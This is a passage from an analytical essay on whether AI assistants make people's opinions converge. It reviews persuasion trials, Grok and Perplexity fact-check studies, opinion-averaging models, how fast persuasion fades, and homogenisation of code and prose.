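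Williams calls the theory "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of assistants, according to a second Hvylya article. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical, and predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits.

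Historically, media also don't divide neatly into two kinds. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* shares the view that AI is a centralizing technology, but notes that printing also helped London's variety of English displace many others. So printing both spread religious disagreement and standardized the language. An assistant could likewise unite people in one respect and not in another.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

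John Burn-Murdoch, a Financial Times columnist, tried to measure the effect. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy preferences and social and political beliefs from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey.

Burn-Murdoch reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left, by similar amounts. On average, hardliners on both sides still moved away from the extremes both when the chatbot knew their politics and when Burn-Murdoch accounted for the fact that supporters of different parties tended to use different chatbots.

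However, no people took part in these conversations. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, explains in UnHerd (2026) that the "users" were language models, half of them instructed to hold particular views from the survey. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the initial opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's response. Rosen-Birch calls the 20% arbitrary because the persuasion experiments Burn-Murdoch cites to justify it used models instructed to persuade.

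That formula produces much of the result by itself. Suppose a chatbot's answer is at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hardliner at 0 moves to 0.12, and one at 1 moves to 0.92. Any chatbot whose answers fall between the two ends of the scale would "moderate" both hardliners. The analysis gives evidence of where chatbots' answers lie and how far they shift towards the user's view, but it can't show how much real people move.

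From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, asks why opinions in Burn-Murdoch's charts keep their two peaks after the conversations instead of forming a single bell curve, and suggests that the chatbots may be too agreeable. The same arithmetic explains the two peaks, because if everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the same point, the spread shrinks by a fifth but both peaks remain. The post's stronger objection is to the scale. It says the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's, so moving away from it is hardly a retreat from extremism.

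Burn-Murdoch also suggests that chatbots push people towards "objective reality". If that were the full explanation, Grok and Gemini would push people towards the same position. But in his results Grok pushes them towards the centre-right and Gemini towards the centre-left, so at least that difference must come from the assistants.

### Fact-checks on request

The evidence is better for factual claims, because people on X ask assistants to check them in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English, made to the assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

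Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. The remaining third were milder disagreements. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study used 188 posts and found a smaller gap. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in this version Grok-3 matched the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time.

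These numbers give the unifying argument moderate support. The bots' level of agreement came close to that of professional fact-checkers, but the professionals disagree on about four posts in ten, and the two bots gave opposite verdicts about one time in seven. Grok-3 is also an old model. Renault and colleagues then showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. On X, the people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

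Assistants may also confirm true claims, which other fact-checkers rarely do. Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. In a large collection of professional fact-checks, only 8% of claims were rated "true". Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections for one another, does not display notes that confirm a post. Doubting something true is also an error, and an assistant that answers every question can correct it. The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own judgement, though in a separate check, a Perplexity model's verdicts matched about four in five of Grok's.

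### From facts to values

Nine in ten of the requests Grok answered in that sample were about whether a claim was true. The study therefore provides little evidence about values. Whether agreement on facts would lead to agreement on values depends on what people base their opinions on.

Suppose the nurse opposes assisted dying because she believes that relatives put pressure on 30% of the patients who ask for it. The student supports it and believes the figure is 5%. Both would accept a law allowing it if the figure were below 10%. If an assistant shows them good evidence that the figure is 4%, their disagreement disappears, although neither has changed any value. But if the nurse thinks it is wrong to end a life deliberately, whatever the figure, the same evidence won't change her view. Agreeing on the facts removes disagreements that rest on factual beliefs and makes disagreements about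 values easier to see.

Burn-Murdoch's survey mixed questions of fact with questions of value, so "expert-aligned" fits only some of it. Experts agree that vaccines don't cause autism, but they have no comparable consensus on how to weigh a patient's choice against the protection of life. Expert opinion also differs from the middle ground. From Arse to Elbow gives the example of climate change, where newspapers moved away from the scientific consensus when they "balanced" scientists with sceptics.

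Assistants bring their own values to these questions. In an experiment described in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked three chatbots the same 15 questions in several languages. The chatbots tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers do not share them. Answers that may look moderate to a liberal reader would look one-sided to a religious conservative. In the averaging models, people on either side of the assistant's position move towards it, whatever that position is, so a fall in extremism does not show that the position is right.

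Matthews concedes that television's consensus had this flaw. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who defied racial segregation on buses in the South. The network's position was moderate for its time but morally wrong, and a few years later Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble.

### What a society gains from different values

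John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of contested opinion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true. More often, he thought, each side has part of the truth and needs the other for the rest. Even a wholly true opinion, in his view, becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it, because people forget the reasons for it.

Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he counted this as a gain. But he regretted that people would lose practice in defending those truths, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. An assistant could be that substitute. *Bridging the Divide* (Willis, 2026) argues that assistants give people a low-risk place to test reasons, rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without the social consequences of a quarrel. People may not use them this way, though, because they have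 to ask for the other side's case first.

Mill also argued that nobody knows in advance which ways of living suit which people, so a society should permit many "experiments of living" and learn from the results. If every hospice followed the same advice about the end of life, nobody could compare that advice with an alternative. Mill already worried that wider education and better communications were making people more alike by exposing them to the same facts and sentiments.

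Convergence can also be unfair to minorities. In the earlier example where the assistant displaced people's own convictions, the gap narrowed only because the person further from the assistant moved, from 0.29 to 0.41. If a group's views are rare in the training data, its members are likely to be the ones who move. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models marginalize under-represented groups in this way and reduce "epistemic friction", the philosopher José Medina's term for the resistance that forces people to re-examine a prevailing worldview.

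Studies disagree about whether well-connected groups solve problems better. David Lazer and Allan Friedman, in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), simulated people working on a hard problem and copying better solutions from their contacts. Well-connected groups improved faster at first but settled on a solution too early, and groups in which solutions spread slowly did better in the end. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 real people for *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), and the well-connected groups did better. Both studies used problems with a score that everyone could see. A society choosing between values has no such score, which makes it harder to notice that it has settled too early.

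These arguments have good replies. Some variety exists only because people are mistaken, as when the nurse and the student disagreed about the figure for pressured patients, and losing it does little harm. Some exists because groups never meet. Isolation can shelter an unusual way of life long enough for others to learn from it, but groups that never meet don't challenge each other's opinions, so Mill's argument about challenge gives no reason to value this kind of variety. An assistant can also expose people to a wider range of views even while it reduces the variety in society as a whole, for example by explaining the other side to the nurse if all of her friends share her view.

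### More accurate people, a less accurate crowd

On factual questions, a shared source's effect on accuracy can be calculated. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson used a version of the DeGroot model in which everyone starts with an independent guess that is correct on average. A person's influence is the weight of their first guess in the final consensus. Golub and Jackson proved that, as the population grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. If one member keeps a fifth of the influence, a fifth of that member's error remains in the consensus, however many others join.

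Suppose 10,000 people each make an estimate with an independent error of typical size 10. Their errors mostly cancel, so the error of their average is 10/√10,000 = 0.1. An assistant with a typical error of 3 then gives everyone the same answer, and each person gives that answer a weight of 0.2. The new errors are

one person: √(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 3²) ≈ 8.0

the average: √(0.8² × 0.1² + 0.2² × 3²) ≈ 0.6

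Each person has become more accurate, but the group's average has become six times less accurate. Averaging cannot remove the assistant's mistake, because everyone's answer contains the same one. If people also listen to one another, with a peer weight of 0.3, the formula for a fixed source in the Friedkin–Johnsen model gives the average an error of about 0.86. In the pure DeGroot model, an assistant that never updates has all the influence, so the error would be 3.

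| Situation | Typical error of one person | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 0.1 |
| Assistant, weight 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Assistant, weight 0.92 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| No assistant, everyone shares a bias of 5 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Shared bias of 5, assistant with weight 0.2 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

A weight of 0.92 is best for someone who cares only about their own accuracy, but trust that is sensible for each person can make the group's average less accurate than cautious trust would. Individual accuracy matters to a patient choosing a treatment, while the accuracy of the average matters in an election or a prediction market, which combines many answers.

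The assistant makes the average worse only if people's errors are almost completely independent. With the numbers above, it improves the average if the crowd shares a bias larger than about 1, a tenth of the typical individual error. A correlation of only about 0.01 between people's errors is also enough. Matthews and Williams worry about people who read the same newspapers or follow the same influencers, and those people's errors are surely more correlated than that. Even when errors are independent, the assistant improves the average of any group of fewer than 100 people. For a jury of 12, the average's error falls from 2.9 to 2.4.

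All this assumes that the assistant does not share the crowd's bias. If it learned the same bias from what people wrote, it would confirm their error instead of correcting it. Similarly, in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, a central participant could make a group's average either more or less accurate.

An assistant may also displace independent checks. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that in the three months after Grok launched on X, the numbers of Community Notes contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trends, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop in proposed notes but caution that they have not shown that Grok caused it. If Grok did cause the drop, X gained fast answers but lost some of the independent judgements that could reveal mistakes in them.

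### Shared reasons and a common default

Two people who come to agree after using an assistant may have got there in different ways. The nurse might read the evidence on pressured patients, find it convincing and change her mind. She would then have converged through shared reasons, and would have grounds to change back if the evidence turned out to be wrong. Or she might have ten minutes to answer a hospital consultation, ask the assistant what to write and adopt its answer, "yes, with safeguards". This is convergence through a common default, because she would have adopted "no" if the assistant had suggested it.

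An experiment could separate the effect of shared evidence from the effect of an assistant's lean by giving two groups the same evidence through assistants that lean in opposite directions. Suppose average support starts at 0.50 in both groups and ends at 0.58 with the assistant that leans in favour and 0.52 with the one that leans against. If the two leans are equally strong, the evidence raised support by 0.05, to the midpoint of 0.55, and each lean moved it a further 0.03 in its own direction. The researchers could then tell participants that a key figure in the evidence was false. Opinions that rested on that figure should move back.

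For factual claims, relying on a default source is often reasonable because others can check its record, as with a pharmacist's advice about a dose. But a record of accuracy on vaccines is little evidence of whose values to adopt on euthanasia. Answers also often lack reasons that would be easy to give. In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence, leaving readers little to examine before adopting it.

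The experiment would miss any slant that all assistants share. The Argument notes that the main developers train on overlapping data and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so their assistants may leave out the same considerations. An assistant might give the nurse three sound arguments for safeguards and never mention what disability campaigners say about them. She would be responding to reasons, but only to those the assistant offers by default. To detect this, researchers would have to compare assistants' answers with the arguments that campaigners, hospice staff and religious groups make themselves.

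## How far do assistants move people's opinions, and for how long?

The models described so far assumed an assistant weight, usually 0.2, but it can be estimated from experiments on people. Suppose the nurse rates her support for assisted dying at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an assistant argues for a position at 80. If she then moves to 44, she has covered 4 of the 40 points between her original position and the assistant's, so the weight b for that conversation is 4/40, or 0.1. If everyone moved a tenth of the way towards 80, the gap between any two people would shrink by a tenth. The spread would fall by 10% and the variance by 19%, since 0.9² = 0.81.

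In the averaging models, b is the assistant's lasting share of a person's opinion. Measuring the effect of a single conversation gives b only if that effect doesn't fade.

### What an average shift can hide

Most experiments publish the average shift in opinion, which does not show what happened to the spread. Take two people at 40 and 60 and an assistant at 80. The average can rise by 3 points in several ways:

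| Who moves | Person at 40 | Person at 60 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, a tenth of the way | 44 | 62 | 53 | 18 |
| Both, by 3 points | 43 | 63 | 53 | 20 |
| Only the person nearer the assistant | 40 | 66 | 53 | 26 |

The two become more alike only in the top row. Readers can tell the rows apart only if researchers publish the spread of opinions before and after, or at least the shift for people with different starting opinions.

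People also differ in how much they listen to the assistant. Suppose a population's opinions have an average of 40 and a spread of 20. If half the people ignore the assistant and half give it a weight of 0.2, the average weight, b, is still 0.1, but the spread falls by only 7% because the listeners move away from people who used to agree with them.

### Assistants with instructions to persuade

Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that conversations with an AI model could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Much larger experiments on politics followed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In each conversation, the model argued for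 a fixed stance on one of 707 issues.

Agreement ended 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who disagreed at first, the difference was 15.2 points. If people started at 50 on average and the models argued for 100, the weight b was 9.4/50, or 0.19. That weight would move someone who started at 25 by about 14 points, close to the measured 15.2. A uniform push, as in the middle row of the table, would have moved opponents no more than anyone else.

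Giving a model information about the person it was talking to made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive. A persuasive assistant therefore doesn't need a different argument for each user, which makes it more plausible as a common source of people's opinions. Conversation mattered more. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their experiments were smaller.

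Newer models moved people further. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, the models moved participants by 13.9 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, and members of the public moved them by 4.7. On the same assumptions as before, those shifts correspond to weights of 0.28 for the models, 0.17 for the debaters and 0.09 for the public.

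A conversation with the assistant therefore carried about three times as much weight as one with a random stranger. If the nurse argues with an assistant instead of a stranger, her opinion afterward will depend more on the conversation and less on her own convictions. Friends may carry more weight than strangers, though, and the researchers caution that the models may not be more persuasive than people whom an audience already knows and trusts.

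The models' advantage came from how much information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Everyday assistants also give long, factual answers, so they probably have some of this persuasive power even when they aren't instructed to persuade.

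The models led human persuaders by 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and by 3.7 points among people three quarters of the way up. Averaging predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because people who already agree have less room to move. If an assistant argued for 70 instead of 100, only averaging would predict that someone at 90 would come down. Nobody in these trials started beyond the assistant's position, so the trials could not show whether people on both sides of an assistant's moderate position move towards it.

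Preferences between candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. According to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*, the American sample had 2,306 people, and the models had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) puts the American effect at nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. On a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, a Trump supporter at 90 who moved 4 points towards Harris would have given the model a weight of only 0.04.

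Vote intentions followed a similar pattern. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3 points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. The corresponding differences were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. In Canada, conversations in favour of Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the model was told to avoid facts and evidence. These trials measure persuasion well, but they don't imitate a source that gives everybody the same answer, because some participants heard the case for one candidate and others heard the case for the rival.

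The highest weight comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, who measured a 1.20-point fall in mistaken economic beliefs. Their scale ran from 0 to 4, so nobody could start more than 4 points from the view ChatGPT argued for, and the average weight was at least 1.20/4, or 0.30. People appear to give an assistant more weight on a technical question about rent control than on a presidential candidate they have watched for years, although these studies also used different models and samples.

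### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

An assistant can also influence people while it helps them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant the researchers configured to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions that independent judges found in the posts and the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

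Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* includes their abstract. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an autocomplete system suggested slanted text. Their attitudes moved about 0.5 points towards the system's view on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. If they started at 3, this shift took them a quarter of the way to the system's view if it argued for 5 (b = 0.25), or half of the way if its suggestions amounted to a 4 (b = 0.5).

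The abstract describes attitudes as having "converged toward the AI's position", which here means only that the average moved.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that the suggestions influenced people of all political leanings and had more effect than ready-made arguments. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, much like the general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

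The Cornell researchers' explanation is that users in effect write the biased views themselves, which can alter their attitudes. That fits poorly with the Particle.news report that attitudes moved even when people did not accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an account that covers both cases. Bhat analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 participants, and found that reading and judging suggestions took over from coming up with ideas. A writer who rejects a suggestion has still spent time thinking about the assistant's point instead of looking for one of her own. The writers did not notice the influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

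An AI assistant can help people write without changing their opinions. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people an assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations online. Their partners rated the conversations as better, but policy positions did not change. The assistant was designed to improve the conversations rather than win them, which suggests that opinions moved in the other experiments because the assistants were slanted, not because they helped people write.

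### Assistants closer to everyday use

Most people consult an assistant to get an answer, and its developer has not told it to persuade them. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. In their study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read GPT-4o summaries, all factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

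Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Calculating b from this difference requires knowing how liberal the summaries were. b was about 0.07 if their position was 5 and about 0.19 if it was 4. Both values measure the summaries' effect relative to Wikipedia, which may itself have moved readers.

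Shu and colleagues also tested summaries with a deliberate political slant. Liberal summaries moved liberals by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19, all in the same direction, so the differences between the groups hardly changed. Averaging predicts that conservatives would move most, because they start furthest from a liberal text. Conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points in the conservative direction and had no statistically significant effect on liberals or moderates, a pattern that would widen the gap between conservatives and the rest. The default summaries had no clear effect within any single group, so it is unclear from this study which pattern they follow.

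*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot changed opinions even less. They gave each of 266 Americans a controversial topic. Some discussed it with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, while a control group read a statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by 0.12 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group, and by 0.18 points more when the chatbot had personal information about the user. Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot's answers moved much further towards the users' opinions.

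The chatbot was instructed to oppose each user, so the conversations were debates and not ordinary requests for help. The control group also read an argument against their view, and their opinions changed by 0.75 points. The experiment therefore shows that talking to the chatbot added little to the effect of reading, though the arguments themselves may have changed people's opinions. Jiang and colleagues counted the size of each change without its direction, so the totals also include random wavering and moves away from the chatbot's position.

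The sample was also small. The margin of error on the 0.12 runs from about −0.2 to 0.46, and the top of that range is close to the half-point that Particle.news reports for slanted autocomplete. People and chatbot started 3.46 points apart, so even if all the extra change was towards the chatbot, an effect of 0.12 puts b at about 0.04. The top of the range would put it at 0.13.

### Why the estimates don't combine into one weight

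The table sets out the weights and what each one assumes.

| Experiment | Average shift | Start and assistant's position | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | about 4 of 100 | 90 and 0 (assumed) | 0.04 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, policies | 9.4 of 100 | 50 and 100 (assumed) | 0.19 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policies | 13.9 of 100 | 50 and 100 (assumed) | 0.28 |
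| DiGiuseppe and Robison, economics | 1.20 on a 0–4 scale | at most 4, and 0 | at least 0.30 |
| Slanted autocomplete, from Particle.news | 0.5 on a 1–5 scale | 3 and 5 (assumed) | 0.25 |
| Shu and colleagues, default summaries | 0.10 on a 1–5 scale | 3.47, and 5 (assumed) | 0.07 |
| Jiang and colleagues, standard chatbot | 0.12 on a 1–5 scale | 3.46 points apart | 0.04 |

An average of the last column would mean very little. Some researchers compared the assistant with no persuasion, and others with Wikipedia or an opposing argument. The assistants also had different aims. Persuasion trials measure how far a developer could move opinions by trying, but most of the concern about a dominant assistant is about answers that nobody designed to persuade. A persuasion trial and a chatbot debate share the lowest weight in the table, so the topic matters too.

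The trial settings probably inflate some of the figures. Participants in the trials by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in real political life is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). In the 2026 British trials, people talked about one policy for a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would do so without pay. For everyday answers, a weight below 0.1 per conversation fits the available results better than the 0.2 or 0.3 from the persuasion trials, but this estimate is based on two studies, neither of which measured unprompted use.

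There is even less evidence on how assistants affect the spread of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found larger shifts among people who disagreed at first, which would narrow differences. Shu and colleagues found equal shifts in one case and a widening gap in another. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the question most directly and found that ordinary chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

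### How long the change lasts

If a conversation's effect never faded, even small weights would compound quickly. Ten conversations at b = 0.1 would leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original spread in opinions. If people instead returned to their innate opinions after each conversation, as the fixed anchor in the Friedkin–Johnsen model implies, 90% of the spread would remain after the tenth conversation, the same as after the first.

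Measured decay lies between these extremes. In the 2025 British trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again after more than a month and found that about a third of each person's change in candidate preference remained. The figure would be a quarter if the 16% who did not reply had fully returned to their original preferences. Because this method tracks individuals, it may also count changes unrelated to the conversation. When they compared the randomly assigned groups instead, the remaining difference in candidate preference was about 26% of the original and no longer statistically significant.

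The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 trials, in which Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also tested whether a model could raise money for Save the Children. Right after the conversation, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

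The fading seems to slow down. If a shift shrank by 61% every month, as in the 2025 trials, less than 1% would remain after five months. The measured 14% is far more, and even the bottom of its margin of error is about 3%. The two sets of trials used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears within weeks while a small part lasts a long time.

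These figures show how much repeated conversations could do. Let L be the share of the original spread that has disappeared right after a conversation, and r the part of that loss that survives until the next one. Before the next conversation, the spread is 1 − rL of its original value. The conversation then multiplies it by 1 − b, so the new loss is

L′ = b + (1 − b) r L

The table shows how much of the original spread is left. It uses b = 0.1 and the one-month figure of 39%, distributed evenly over the month.

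| Conversations on the same topic | Right after the tenth | A month after the tenth | Right after each, if they never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 35% | 35% | approaches 0% |
| One a day | 42% | 77% | 22% |
| One a week | 65% | 86% | 64% |
| One a month | 85% | 94% | 85% |
| Everything fades in between | 90% | 100% | 90% |

How often people return to a topic matters as much as how far one conversation moves their opinions. A nurse on a palliative ward might ask about assisted dying every week, but most people would usually go more than a month without asking. Their opinions on assisted dying would stay nearly as varied as before, unless the assistant raised related considerations when answering other questions.

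This conclusion could change if part of each shift is permanent. If 14% of each shift never faded, each conversation would permanently remove about 1.4% of the spread, leaving 87% after ten conversations and 24% after a hundred. The follow-up at five to ten months doesn't show whether the remainder is permanent or still slowly fading.

The calculations also assume that the tenth conversation moves people as far as the first, but later conversations may move them less because the assistant runs out of new arguments. In the estimation experiment by Becker and colleagues, people gave more weight to their own answers in the second revision than in the first. But Karell, a researcher on the study of historical summaries, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects "are modest but could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

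None of these experiments had people return to the same topic with an assistant for weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research. A trial could randomly assign people to discuss one issue with an assistant weekly for ten weeks, once, or never, and record everyone's opinion before, just after and six months later. If the weight stays at 0.1 and shifts fade as they did in the 2025 trials, the weekly group should end the ten weeks with about 65% of its original spread of opinion, or about 90% if each shift disappears before the next conversation.

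## Does the likeness reach values, or stop at wording?

Sceptics accept that people who share an assistant may come to write alike, but think they keep their own opinions. If thousands of people on both sides of the assisted-dying debate used the assistant's phrase about safeguards in their letters, a researcher who compared only the wording would report convergence, even though nobody had changed their mind. Sceptics think much of the evidence for homogenization shows only this similarity in wording.

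### Code that looks alike and works differently

Computer code offers the clearest support for the sceptics, because what a program does is easier to separate from how it is written than an essay's ideas are from its wording. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so differences between their programs reflect differences in how they solved it.

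The most striking change is in the choice of seed, a fixed number that a program making random choices can start from so that anyone who reruns it gets the same result. Programmers rarely care which number it is, and many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42% of the programs with a seed used the number 42. By May 2026 the share had reached 92%, compared with the 56% or so it would have reached at its earlier rate of growth.

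Burtch then masked the seeds and measured the distance between programs in each contest in two ways. The first measure compares their text by counting words and pairs of words. The second uses a code-search model that places programs close together if they do similar things. On artificial programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables, the first measure grouped programs by naming style and the second grouped them by method. For each measure, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs and the "effective rank", roughly the number of independent ways a contest's programs differ. Negative numbers in the table mean programs became more alike.

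| | Literal text | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance: change in monthly trend after ChatGPT (95% interval) | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Effective rank: change in monthly trend after ChatGPT (95% interval) | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | +0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |
| Average distance: change by early 2026 among people who competed before ChatGPT | −0.032 | −0.002 |
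| Average distance: difference for each extra 10 percentage points of AI use in a contest | −0.017 | −0.009 |

The effective rank fell clearly for text and not at all for approach, which is the best result for the sceptics. The average distance is less decisive because its interval for approach includes a fall as fast as the one for text. The study found no convergence in approach on this measure but cannot rule it out. In the last row, however, contests with more signs of AI use had more similar approaches. That difference was statistically significant and about half as large as the difference in text.

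Burtch attributes the pattern to what people leave to the assistant. A contestant might tell it which algorithm to use but not specify the random seed or variable names, so the assistant fills in its defaults. Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch also cites a randomized trial in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

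If this explanation is right, the effect on values depends on what people ask for. Someone who requests "a letter against the bill" delegates only the wording, while someone who asks "should I support the bill?" also delegates part of the position. Burtch expects approaches to converge more when people let the assistant choose them.

Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed, which most writing does not. In an experiment by Jo and Raghavan, participants rewarded for differing from others produced more varied texts and copied less of the AI's wording than those rewarded for quality alone. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean essay on why AI-assisted writing looks alike.

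### Similar style, unchanged meaning?

The largest study of prose also appears to support the sceptics. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. According to a Scimex press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), language models make styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

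The study first looked at Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards, and measured how much the texts from each month varied in writing complexity. After ChatGPT's release, this variance began to fall among the Reddit stories and news articles, and fell faster among the abstracts, where it was already declining. The share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles, perhaps because editors already impose a common style.

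Sourati and colleagues then had three language models rewrite 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT. In most combinations of model, instruction and source, the variance of complexity fell by between a fifth and a half (halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by 29%). To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, they scored each one's similarity to its original, and 87% scored above 0.95 out of 1.

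That check can't show whether different people's texts moved closer together in meaning. Suppose rewriting moves the position in the nurse's letter from 0.2 to 0.25, and the position in the student's letter from 0.8 to 0.75. Each letter still closely resembles its original, but the gap between them has narrowed from 0.6 to 0.5. Small changes can make a population more alike if they pull everyone towards the same point. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such changes even though they had told the models to preserve the meaning.

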